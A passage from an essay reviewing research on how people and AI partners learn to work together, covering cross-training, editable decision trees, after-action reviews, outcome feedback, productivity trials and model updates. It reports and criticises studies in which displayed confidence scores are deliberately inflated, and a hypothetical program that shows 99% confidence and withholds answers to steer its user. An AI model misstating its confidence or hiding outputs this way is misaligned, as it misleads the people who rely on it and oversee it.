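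These changes can happen at different times. In *joint practice*, the person and the machine rehearse a task together and both learn from each attempt. In *adjustment between rounds*, they stop after a period of work so that the person, an engineer or the machine's own software can revise the machine's behaviour. A developer can also *fit a machine in advance* to human habits, using records of how other people behaved. Such a machine may suit a typical user from the first day, but it has not been adapted to the particular person who will use it.

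### Cross-training and perturbation training

The best-known methods of joint practice, cross-training and perturbation training, come from human teams. Members can cross-train by hearing about each other's duties, watching them or swapping jobs. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) reports that swapping has the strongest link with better team performance. In perturbation training, members keep their own jobs and cope with a disruption, such as a storm or a dead radio, whereas in the spacecraft simulation the machine made the mistakes.

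*Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared both methods with *procedural training*, in which a team repeats a standard routine. Twenty-six human teams flew nine missions with a simulated drone, three of which tested how they adapted to new situations. Teams that had trained with disruptions significantly outperformed the others on two of those three, and procedurally trained teams adapted least. Cross-trained teams gained significantly in shared knowledge of teamwork but had the highest average on only one of the three, so even among humans, learning more about one's partners did not guarantee the best performance.

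Nikolaidis and Shah adapted job-swapping for a robot. They recruited 36 people at MIT for a task in which the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place every screw first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one before they placed the next. The researchers asked each person's preference and then deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

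The robot's plan depended on two sets of numbers. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the work moves from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. Since the person's choice was the only source of uncertainty, T was in effect the robot's model of the person. R(s, a) is the value to the robot of taking action a in state s. Training took place in a virtual workshop and alternated between two phases:

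- In the forward phase, the person placed screws and the robot drilled. The robot updated T by counting what the person did.
- In the rotation phase, the person drilled and the robot placed screws as T predicted the person would. Whenever the person took a drilling action, the robot raised its value by a fixed amount: new R(s, a) = R(s, a) + r.

After each cycle, the robot calculated a new plan. It had learned what a person was likely to do by watching her place the screws, and what she wanted it to do by watching her drill. People in a comparison group placed the screws throughout, without swapping jobs, and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a standard way to train a robot. Everyone then did the task with a real robot.

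| Measure | Swapped jobs | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time in which both were moving | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

All four differences were statistically significant. The times come from the 20 people who shared one preference, to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last. The paper puts the reduction in waiting at 41%, but its averages give 29%. (The comparison group waited 41% longer than the group that swapped.)

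The researchers calculated the 96% by asking people which drilling action they preferred at each step and comparing the answers with the robot's plan. This doesn't show that people had come to understand the robot, because a robot that had copied someone's wishes perfectly would score 100% even if that person had learned nothing about it. Twenty-eight of the 36 participants kept the same preference throughout, so the robot probably did most of the adapting. The researchers did not ask people to predict when the robot would succeed, but they noticed that some people in the comparison group waited because they were unsure what their robot would do next, which suggests that expectations played some part. The two groups' robots also used different learning methods, so the benefit may not have come from swapping jobs.

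Matching the person's wishes counted as success because the screws could go in any order, but invoices have right answers. If the bookkeeper swapped jobs with a program that rewarded whatever she did, it would learn her mistakes along with her preferences, and its answers would more often repeat what she already believed. What it learned would also be specific to her. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes cross-training as learning an individual model for each human teammate, so a colleague who borrowed the program would get one adapted to the bookkeeper.

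Swapping roles also becomes impractical when jobs differ widely or the team is large. In *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) therefore kept people and robots in their own roles and varied the conditions instead. Thirty-six people each worked with a simulated robot to put out five house fires. Wind spread the fires, and dryness made houses burn out sooner. At every step, one partner either suggested actions for both or announced its own, and the pair had ten seconds to decide.

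Every pair practised six times. Some always practised in calm, damp conditions, while others also had wind in one session and dryness in another. In the pairs with varied practice, some robots used AdaPT, a method that stores what it learned under each condition and draws on whichever lessons suit a new one. The rest used a standard method that keeps revising a single set of lessons. The researchers then tested all the pairs in calm conditions and in two new mixtures of wind and dryness.

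On one of the two new mixtures, AdaPT pairs did significantly better than pairs who had practised only in calm conditions, and they did no worse in the calm. They also beat the pairs with the standard robot on two of the three tests, although the people in both groups had practised under the same conditions. People's practice therefore did not make up for a robot that learned badly. The experiment is less informative about what the people learned, because in the comparison between calm and varied practice, the robot's experience and learning method differed along with the person's experience.

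Ramakrishnan and colleagues also counted how often people accepted the robot's suggestions, and took more acceptance as a sign of agreement. More acceptance could equally be a sign of over-reliance. Agreement rates had the same weakness in the example of the bookkeeper's invoices.

### Lower expectations or better habits

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared training people's expectations with training their coordination. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Two members of each team were participants. The third, the pilot, was a person following a script, but the participants believed the pilot was an AI agent.

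Ten teams had calibration training. They learned from slides that the agent was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and that they should be persistent with it. When the agent was slow to respond during a practice mission, a researcher prompted them to send the message again. Another ten teams had coordination training, in which the agent set an example by asking for missing essential information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, and by passing on its own information sooner. The last ten teams had ordinary training. All 30 teams then flew five 40-minute missions, during which equipment sometimes broke and the agent sometimes misunderstood messages or flew to the wrong place.

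Teams with coordination training overcame significantly more of the agent's failures than the ordinary group and photographed targets more efficiently. The researchers had expected calibration training to help with the failures, but teams that received it did not perform significantly better than the ordinary group on either measure. Their trust held up better on a single question, "I trusted the pilot", but a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. Trust that survives failures is not necessarily accurate, and the study did not compare trust with how often the agent was right.

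The agent returned to its normal behaviour after the practice mission, so the better coordination must have come from habits people had picked up. A developer can therefore teach users something by temporarily changing the machine. But the habit that helped here was sharing information promptly, and these teams may have had no better idea of when the agent would fail.

### A teammate that people can rewrite

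In the experiments so far, people influenced the machine by working with it or rating it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Munje and colleagues let participants rewrite the machine's rules. Fifty people played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more for soups with mixed ingredients, which were easier to make together.

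The AI cook followed a *decision tree*, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that ends in actions such as fetching an onion. The trees were tiny, with two possible endings in one kitchen and three in the other. People played four rounds in each kitchen under one of five conditions, with ten people in each:

- They could edit the tree after each round, adding questions or changing actions.
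- The AI revised its own tree for five minutes, using the person's recent play, and then displayed it.
- They saw the tree, which never changed.
- They had the same unchanging cook but never saw the tree.
- They played with a neural network that developers had trained in advance with many simulated partners. Its workings were hidden.

In the kitchen with the barrier, teams with the neural network scored highest, and no group improved significantly over the four rounds. In the open kitchen, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than those in the other three tree conditions, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of teams with the neural network. Scores rose over the rounds for people who edited the tree and for those whose AI revised itself.

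Seeing the tree without being able to change it made no measurable difference. When the machine's rules were poor, explaining them gave people little they could use. Even a helpful rule can be too complicated to use during play. Bowers and colleagues interviewed 60 people who had flown simulated aircraft with an AI partner, and 23 said that understanding how the AI chose its route and targets helped. Most of those who commented on the AI's two exact formulas found them too complex to use.

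Someone who edits a tree can form accurate expectations directly because she knows which rule she wrote, though she may still be wrong about how well it will work. Paleja and colleagues measured scores, workload and people's impressions of their teammate, none of which shows whether editors could predict its behaviour better than other participants. Editors familiar with decision trees improved more in the open kitchen, and ratings of the editing tool ranged from good to poor. Editors also had unlimited time between rounds, which may have helped them think about strategy.

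The study also shows what can go wrong when developers train a machine in advance to work with people. One publicly available agent had trained with simulated partners that imitated human players. When a person tried to pass ingredients across a counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the pair scored nothing. When the person gave up and worked separately, as the agent did, the pair scored 40. The neural network in the main experiment was trained by a method in which about a third of the simulated partners acted at random. Paleja and colleagues suspect that it learned to make up for useless partners by doing everything alone. In the open kitchen, no group scored close to a simple hand-written strategy in which both cooks shared ingredients.

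### Confidence scores altered for human use

Developers can also adjust the confidence a machine reports to suit how people respond to it. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) proposes showing people a deliberately inaccurate confidence score. If people give accurate scores too little weight, an exaggerated score may help them make better decisions.

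They first collected data on how people use advice. Online workers answered yes-or-no questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. Each worker marked an answer and a confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move the marker. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. It was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. Participants didn't move their marker about half the time.

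The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the marker and another to predict how far. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. Let A be the advice's true confidence in log-odds, positive for one answer and negative for the other. The person sees

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α|A| + β))).

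With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is unchanged. A larger α stretches the differences between scores, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, advice with a true confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and no advice appears with less than 73%. The recommended answer stays the same.

In a new experiment, 50 people per task saw either the original or the altered scores, and the altered ones improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain without refitting the formula. There, the altered scores raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement was statistically significant across the combined American and British data (p = 0.009).

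These results seem to contradict the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, in which people gained less from an overconfident AI than from a well-calibrated one. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. The AI in that experiment was only about five points more accurate than people alone, so following it more could do little good. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people in the first round of data collection were right 64% of the time without it, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues likewise found the largest gains where the advice was most accurate.

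One objection is that the altered score misleads people. If the bookkeeper sees 80% beside an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, she may skip a check she would otherwise have made, or tell a client the deduction is fairly safe. The formula is also the same for everyone, so a colleague who already takes scores at face value would now rely on the program too much. The benefit may not last either, since Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct an overconfident score within 50 trials when they got feedback. If the bookkeeper did the same, the vendor would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect, and she would have good reason to stop believing the score at all. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt over time.

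They agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead its users, and say that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that the AI that performs best on its own may not be the best one for a person to use. Still, they argue that people are poor at intuitive probability, so someone who reads "70%" may not absorb what it implies, and changing the number could nudge her to act accordingly. A developer with a perfect model of how one person uses advice could correct exactly for her biases. They think the method could be practical if the model of human behaviour were accurate enough.

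Whether the altered score gives her a false belief depends on why she underuses the true one. Suppose she halves the program's evidence, measured in log-odds, so that a true 70% affects her decision as if it were about 60%. If the program displays 84%, which has double the log-odds of 70%, halving brings it back to 70%. If she halves it because she thinks the program overstates its confidence, she now correctly believes that "84%" means 70%, and the alteration has made her expectations more accurate. If she takes the number at face value but dislikes giving up her own answer, she makes the right decision while believing that the program is right 84% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured people's final answers, which would be the same in both cases.

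### When the machine compensates for a false belief

A pair can even perform well because the machine has learned to compensate for the person's mistakes. Suppose, as in the first section, that the bookkeeper is wrong about which invoices her program handles better than she does. She overrules it on routine invoices, where it is better, and follows it on unusual ones, where it is worse, so she gets 65% right.

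Her vendor now trains the program to make her final decisions as accurate as possible. The program learns from her records to display 99% confidence on routine invoices, which is enough to overcome her doubts, and to show no answer on unusual ones, so she has to decide those herself. The pair then gets 85% right, the same as a bookkeeper with accurate expectations would achieve with the original program. She still believes the program is at its best on unusual invoices, and she is now less likely to find out otherwise because she no longer sees its answers to them.

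She expects about 85% of the invoices to come out right, and they do. That may be enough for an ordinary working day. But she is responsible for the results, and because she doesn't understand the pattern, she couldn't tell when the arrangement had stopped working. If the firm switched to a program that displayed every answer with its true confidence, she could fall back to 65%, while a colleague who understood the pattern would stay at 85%. By the definition used here, co-training has improved the team but hasn't calibrated her expectations.

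A team can become more accurate without the person's beliefs about the machine becoming more accurate, because team accuracy depends only on the final decisions, and many combinations of human belief and machine behaviour lead to the same decisions. A change in the machine can therefore cancel out an error in the person's beliefs. Beliefs can also improve without the team improving, as when someone learns a strong model's weak spots but cannot do any better on them herself. In tasks that require coordination, shared beliefs may even matter more than true ones. Two movers who both wrongly think that the back door is wider will at least carry the table in the same direction. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite a study in which human teams with accurate but dissimilar ideas of the task did worse than teams whose ideas were less accurate but more alike.

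To find out what the person and the machine have each learned, researchers could swap partners after joint training, pairing the trained person with an unadapted machine and the adapted machine with an untrained person. The bookkeeper in the example would lose her whole advantage after the swap. Testing whether she could predict the program's answers would reveal the problem sooner, as long as the test included the answers the program now withholds.

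### Experiments with language-model agents

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 train people and language-model agents together, and fewer still measure whether people's expectations become more accurate. In interviews, 22 competitive video-game players who practise with AI teammates said their training concentrates on task skills and does little to help them understand the AI. They considered cross-training essential. In a later online experiment with a teammate built on ChatGPT, a form of cross-training in which people observe their partner's role increased trust and improved shared understanding and team effectiveness, though higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

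*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching people an unfamiliar logistics task, guided and self-paced practice. Showing people early on how to use the AI's help made the teams much more robust. This is evidence about how to train the person. A machine that adapts to its user also has to keep up as the user changes. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese), which reports an experiment with 60 people, found that people actively adapt to AI teammates, even when those teammates change. An agent that has adjusted to a user's earlier habits may therefore be compensating for a mistake the user no longer makes.

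A language model is much easier to adjust between rounds than a decision tree, because the bookkeeper can write "ask me about any restaurant bill over $200" instead of editing branches. But the model may not follow the instruction, whereas a tree always follows its branches. The coding agents in *CooperBench* broke commitments they had made to each other. So she would still need to test the rule on a batch of restaurant bills and count how often the agent asks.

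## Learning after the task and after the machine changes

A review after the work can cover failures that no instructor foresaw, because it uses the bookkeeper's actual cases, the program's answers, and her decisions to accept or reject those answers. If the program starts misreading a new kind of digital receipt in March, a course written in January won't cover it. A review can also show how often the program fails in ordinary use, unlike a practice batch with staged errors, where the error rate is deliberately unrealistic.

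But she can learn only from cases where she finds out the right answer, and these may be a biased sample. If she accepts a wrong "yes", a tax inspector may object a year later, but if she accepts a wrong "no", the client pays slightly too much tax and probably nobody notices. Someone who reviewed only the complaints would conclude that the program is too generous, even if it wrongly said "no" just as often. To avoid this, the firm could have an expert check a random sample of invoices, including ones that caused no trouble.

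### The after-action review

The US Army devised the *after-action review* in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks the group what was supposed to happen, what happened and why, and the group agrees on what to do differently. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit from such reviews.

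Their group at Oregon State University adapted the method for one person deciding whether and when to rely on an AI agent. *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) sets out seven steps. The table adds what each might look like for the bookkeeper.

| Step | What the person does | The bookkeeper's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Learns how the review will work | Takes 30 of last month's invoices that an expert has checked |
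| 2. Explain the objectives | Learns what the AI is trying to achieve | Reads what the program counts as deductible |
| 3. What was supposed to happen | Predicts the AI's next decisions | Writes down what the program will answer and whether it will be right |
| 4. What happened | Watches and describes the decisions | Looks at the program's answer and the expert's |
| 5. Why it happened | Gives her own explanation, notes anything good, bad or interesting, then sees the AI's explanation | Suggests why the program took a private dinner for a business one |
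| 6. Lesson from this decision | Decides whether she would let the AI make this kind of decision, and what she would change | Decides whether to accept its answers on restaurant bills |
| 7. Overall lesson | Considers what went well, what went badly and what to do next time | Revises her list of invoices to check |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision or short run of decisions. She writes down a prediction first, so the review also tests her expectations, and she can't persuade herself later that she saw a mistake coming.

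Mai and colleagues tried the process on 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no AI courses. The students watched an AI agent play a version of the game *StarCraft II* and reviewed every third decision. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, and only one said the process didn't help. But several became certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead. A structured review can therefore leave people with false beliefs about an AI system if nobody corrects their explanations.

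*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a later controlled experiment in which 65 experienced players watched the agent lose a game and looked for faults in a diagram of its reasoning. The diagram contained ten known faults. In one, the agent expected a damaged base to regain health, which the game's rules don't allow. Everyone predicted the agent's moves and saw the same diagram. The review group also had to explain the agent's actions and say what they would change. They worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label the problems they found.

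| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Known faults found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Reports that matched a known fault (precision) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The share of faults found rose about threefold with review. Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

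The review group also spent significantly more time on the task, so part of the benefit may have come from extra effort. Even with the review, people missed most of the faults, although the researchers had exaggerated some of them because pilot participants could rarely find them. More than four-fifths of the reports matched no known fault. Someone who believed all her own reports might stop relying on the agent where its reasoning was sound. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants never had to decide afterwards whether to rely on the agent.

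Reviewing a longer or more complicated task takes more support. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added visual tools for agents that operate in complex environments. A tool in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) replays a mission from the person's viewpoint and the agent's side by side. The person can then ask a language model questions, such as why the agent kept chopping wood when they already had enough to build the house. The language model relies on a timestamped log of events to answer accurately. The agent in that example follows a decision tree, so the log can record which branch it was on, but a log of a language-model agent's actions would not necessarily show why it took them.

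### What outcome feedback teaches

A review after a task, like a practice session, needs outcome feedback, but most experiments on people and AI leave it out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. That meta-analysis had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was right.

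Berger and colleagues measured *synergy*, the team's performance minus that of the better partner alone, in standard deviations. It averaged 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, though neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. When it gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because an explanation helps people only if they can find out whether it led them to the right answer.

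However, only 24 of the 370 results combined feedback with explanations, and none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. But most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which mixes early and later attempts and may hide some learning.

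In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether students received feedback. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each student, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. A randomly chosen half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

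| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback followed the assistant far more often when it had a good record, but without feedback its record made no significant difference, even after four false arguments in a row.

The assistant was wrong in the fifth conversation whatever its record, so a lower figure is better in every cell. Students who had learned that their assistant was reliable gave up a right answer more often than those who had received no feedback about the same assistant. They had learned something true about its average accuracy, which seems to have made its first mistake more persuasive, but nothing in those conversations could have taught them which kinds of answer to doubt. The feedback had also shown them that they had been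 confidently wrong on two of the first four questions.

An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, with 128 students and no feedback, suggests that people can notice unreliability without acting on it. Students rated the always-right assistant as mistaken less often than assistants that had been right half the time or never. Yet in the last conversation, all three assistants persuaded students about equally often, 88% to 90% of the time.

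Feedback can also fail earlier, by not changing a person's expectations. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, re-analysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In each of 30 trials, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. After 67.3% of the outcomes, the rating didn't change.

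The researchers compared the ratings with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

Here p is the starting estimate, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since, and S is the number of past cases the starting estimate is worth. On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as this rule required, but the ratings that moved at all moved about as far as the rule required on average. The low overall average therefore combined many ratings that did not change with fewer that changed by a sensible amount, although excluding the unchanged ratings was bound to raise the average.

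Someone whose rating doesn't change may still have learned something. If p is 80% and S is 10, a right answer should raise the estimate only to 81.8%, and few people would move a slider for that. A wrong answer should lower it to 72.7%, which is harder to ignore. People who never changed their ratings started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else (29.5 points against 30.5) but finished further from it (29.5 against 21.1). At least some of them seem not to have learned something that others did.

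Biswas and colleagues distinguish both of these problems from a third, in which a person's beliefs about the AI change but her reliance on it doesn't. Their analysis did not test for this third problem. The distinction matters to trainers because the remedies differ. When expectations don't change, Biswas and colleagues suggest trying summaries of the AI's whole record or questions that prompt reflection. People whose expectations change but whose decisions stay the same may need help turning their beliefs into a rule for when to rely on the AI.

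In all these experiments, people received feedback between cases, so they are only indirect evidence for a later debrief. By the end of the month, the bookkeeper may have forgotten why she accepted an answer, and she will have repeated some mistakes in the meantime. But she can compare 50 outcomes at once, sorted by type of invoice, and notice a pattern that would be hard to see in single results.

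She may learn more from the invoices if she judges each one afresh before she looks at the expert's answer. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models people who judge claims with an AI's help and then read a correct explanation. In the model, people learn mainly by trying to check the evidence themselves before they read the explanation, and they learn little from the explanation alone. The theory rests on simulations so far, and it concerns skill at the task more than knowledge of the machine.

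### Experience without measurement

People who use AI every day may feel they already know what it does for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they used it, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

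Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers had recorded how long each task took, but they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Each had done only about 15 tasks, so one person's records could hardly have revealed the slowdown. Even the estimate from all 246 tasks had a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer with AI. To learn whether its program saves time, a firm could copy METR's method by choosing at random which batches of invoices staff do without it, then pooling the results.

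The trial measured speed, and people may judge a machine's accuracy better than the time it saves them. It also included few developers, and they knew their large, mature projects unusually well. But experts who had only read about the study made a bigger error in the same direction. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025, after the tools had changed, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers these estimates very weak evidence and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50%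 of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason.

A developer who kept believing that AI saved her a fifth of her time may therefore have become roughly right because the tools improved, without her learning anything about them. Some evidence suggests that developers knew where AI would help most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

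In early 2026, METR also surveyed technical workers about the value of what they produced. Value can differ from speed because people with AI may take on work they would otherwise have skipped (METR, 2026). According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, the 349 respondents put their gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times. They may be right, but the survey relied on self-reports, and developers' self-reports had been inaccurate a year earlier.

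### How updates make training stale

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* illustrates the danger of updates with the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she acts on mistakes that the old model didn't make.

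Bansal and colleagues, who wrote that paper, measure the disruption with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

An online game tested how updating an AI affects how well people work with it. Workers saw 150 objects and, for each one, could accept the AI's verdict on whether it was defective or give up the chance of a reward to get a certain answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. At first the AI was right 80% of the time and erred on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. After 75 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Teams then did better than with the old AI if the update introduced no new errors, but worse if the AI now erred on objects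 it had previously judged correctly, because workers had to learn the pattern of errors again.

Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The larger dataset improved every model, but compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

Even a perfect score doesn't mean that the old training is still good enough. The bookkeeper, who is right on 75% of invoices by herself, has learned to follow the program on routine invoices and overrule it on unusual ones. The table shows two possible updates to the program. The first adds no new errors. The second improves the program's average accuracy but makes it worse on routine invoices, and its new errors are independent of the old ones within each kind of invoice.

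| | Old program | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's accuracy on routine invoices | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Program's accuracy on unusual invoices | 55% | 95% | 98% |
| Program's average accuracy | 75% | 95% | 89% |
| Compatibility score | – | 100% | 87% |
| Her accuracy if she keeps her old habit | 85% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Her accuracy with the best new habit | 85% | 95% | 89% |

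After the first update, she stays at 85% when 95% was possible. She wouldn't notice a problem, since she makes no more mistakes than before. After the second, she gets worse even though the program has improved by 14 points. The firm could detect the second problem from the compatibility score, but not the first.

Her past experience also slows her down. Suppose she has seen the old program's answers to 100 unusual invoices, of which 55 were right, and she learns by the rule Biswas and colleagues used as their benchmark. If she treats the first update as the same program, she needs to see more than 100 further results on unusual invoices before her estimate of its accuracy passes 75%, when she should start following it. If somebody tells her the program has changed, and she counts her old experience as only 10 cases, she needs just over 10 further results.

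Feedback alone may not reveal a gradual change in an assistant's accuracy. In Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 people judged whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from an automated assistant. Over 300 trials, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Everyone learned the right answer after every trial, yet trust did not follow the assistant's accuracy in either group. People who started with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and their performance fell as it got worse, which suggests they kept relying on it. These results differ from those of Jones and colleagues, whose students responded strongly to feedback. One possible reason is that an assistant that is always wrong is easier to recognise than one that declines ten points at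 a time. The two studies also measured different things. Holland and Neyedli asked people how much they trusted the assistant but did not directly record how often they followed it.

Developers can reduce the disruption by training the new model to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual measure of error, L, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L_c = L + λ × D.

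D is the new model's error counted again, but only on cases the old model got right. With λ = 1, a new mistake on one of these cases counts twice as much as a mistake on a case the old model also got wrong. Increasing λ raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, and with a greater loss later. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. In one of its tests, the best version for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the improvement was only about 4% for some users and was 60% for another.

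A firm that buys its program from a vendor can't apply such a penalty, but it can measure compatibility on its own invoices. Compatibility limits the damage from an update, but users still have to learn what the new version does better. The bookkeeper would keep overruling the improved program on unusual invoices until someone told her she no longer needed to.

### When retraining is worth its cost

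A firm doesn't need to retrain anyone just because the program has improved. If an update raises the program's accuracy on unusual invoices from 55% to 70%, the bookkeeper should still overrule it on those invoices, because she gets 75% of them right.

Suppose that retraining would raise her accuracy by Δ, that she will handle N invoices before the next update, and that each error costs L minutes to put right. Retraining takes T minutes of her time. Somebody must also spend P minutes testing the new version and preparing the lesson, a cost that k users share. Retraining saves time if

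N × Δ × L > T + P/k.

Suppose an error wastes an hour, retraining takes three hours per bookkeeper, and preparing the training takes 40 hours. If retraining raises accuracy by ten percentage points, a single bookkeeper must handle more than 430 invoices before the next update for it to save time overall. If the same preparation serves 20 bookkeepers, each must handle more than 50. With a gain of one point, the thresholds are 4,300 and 500.

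At the current pace of releases, N may be small. Papers from 2026 alone tested GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8. Jones and colleagues report that the GPT-4.5 model in their experiments is no longer in use. If the bookkeeper handles 400 invoices a month and her vendor changes the model every three months, N is 1,200. Retraining her alone is worthwhile for a ten-point gain but not for a one-point gain, though retraining 20 bookkeepers together could be worthwhile for either. Firms whose errors do far more damage than an hour of lost work would have reason to retrain for smaller gains.

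Most of the work in this example is finding out what has changed. After the first update in the table, staff only need to be told to follow the program on unusual invoices too. The firm can reduce the work of preparation by saving a set of old invoices with known answers and running each new version on them before staff see it. With 100 unusual invoices in the set, the accuracy estimate for a program that is 95% accurate has a standard error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 55% to 95%, but not one from 93% to 95%. The firm also has to add recent invoices from time to time so that the set includes kinds of cases that didn't exist when it was built.

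If a vendor lets customers stay on an old version, the firm can postpone the update until it has run this test. In the example, waiting would protect the bookkeeper from the second update, which lowers her accuracy until she relearns. The first update would not harm her even if she learned nothing about it.

Frequent updates also affect what is worth teaching. A list of one version's failures may be out of date within a few months. Someone who has learned to predict a program's answers, check them and record the results could do the same with the first 50 invoices from any new version. Khanna and colleagues found that such a routine helps people find faults in the agent in front of them, but did not test whether people keep using it unprompted when the agent changes.

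## Training compared with help during the task

Every update to the bookkeeper's program may make part of her training outdated, and she may forget the rest. In-task calibration doesn't rely on her memory, because she gets it while deciding about an invoice, and the vendor can revise it whenever the program changes. If it were good enough, her firm would have little reason to train her.

Some methods used during the task give the user information about the AI system's current output. Others make the user think before accepting it. Still others estimate how much the user trusts the system and respond to that estimate.

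### Information about the current output

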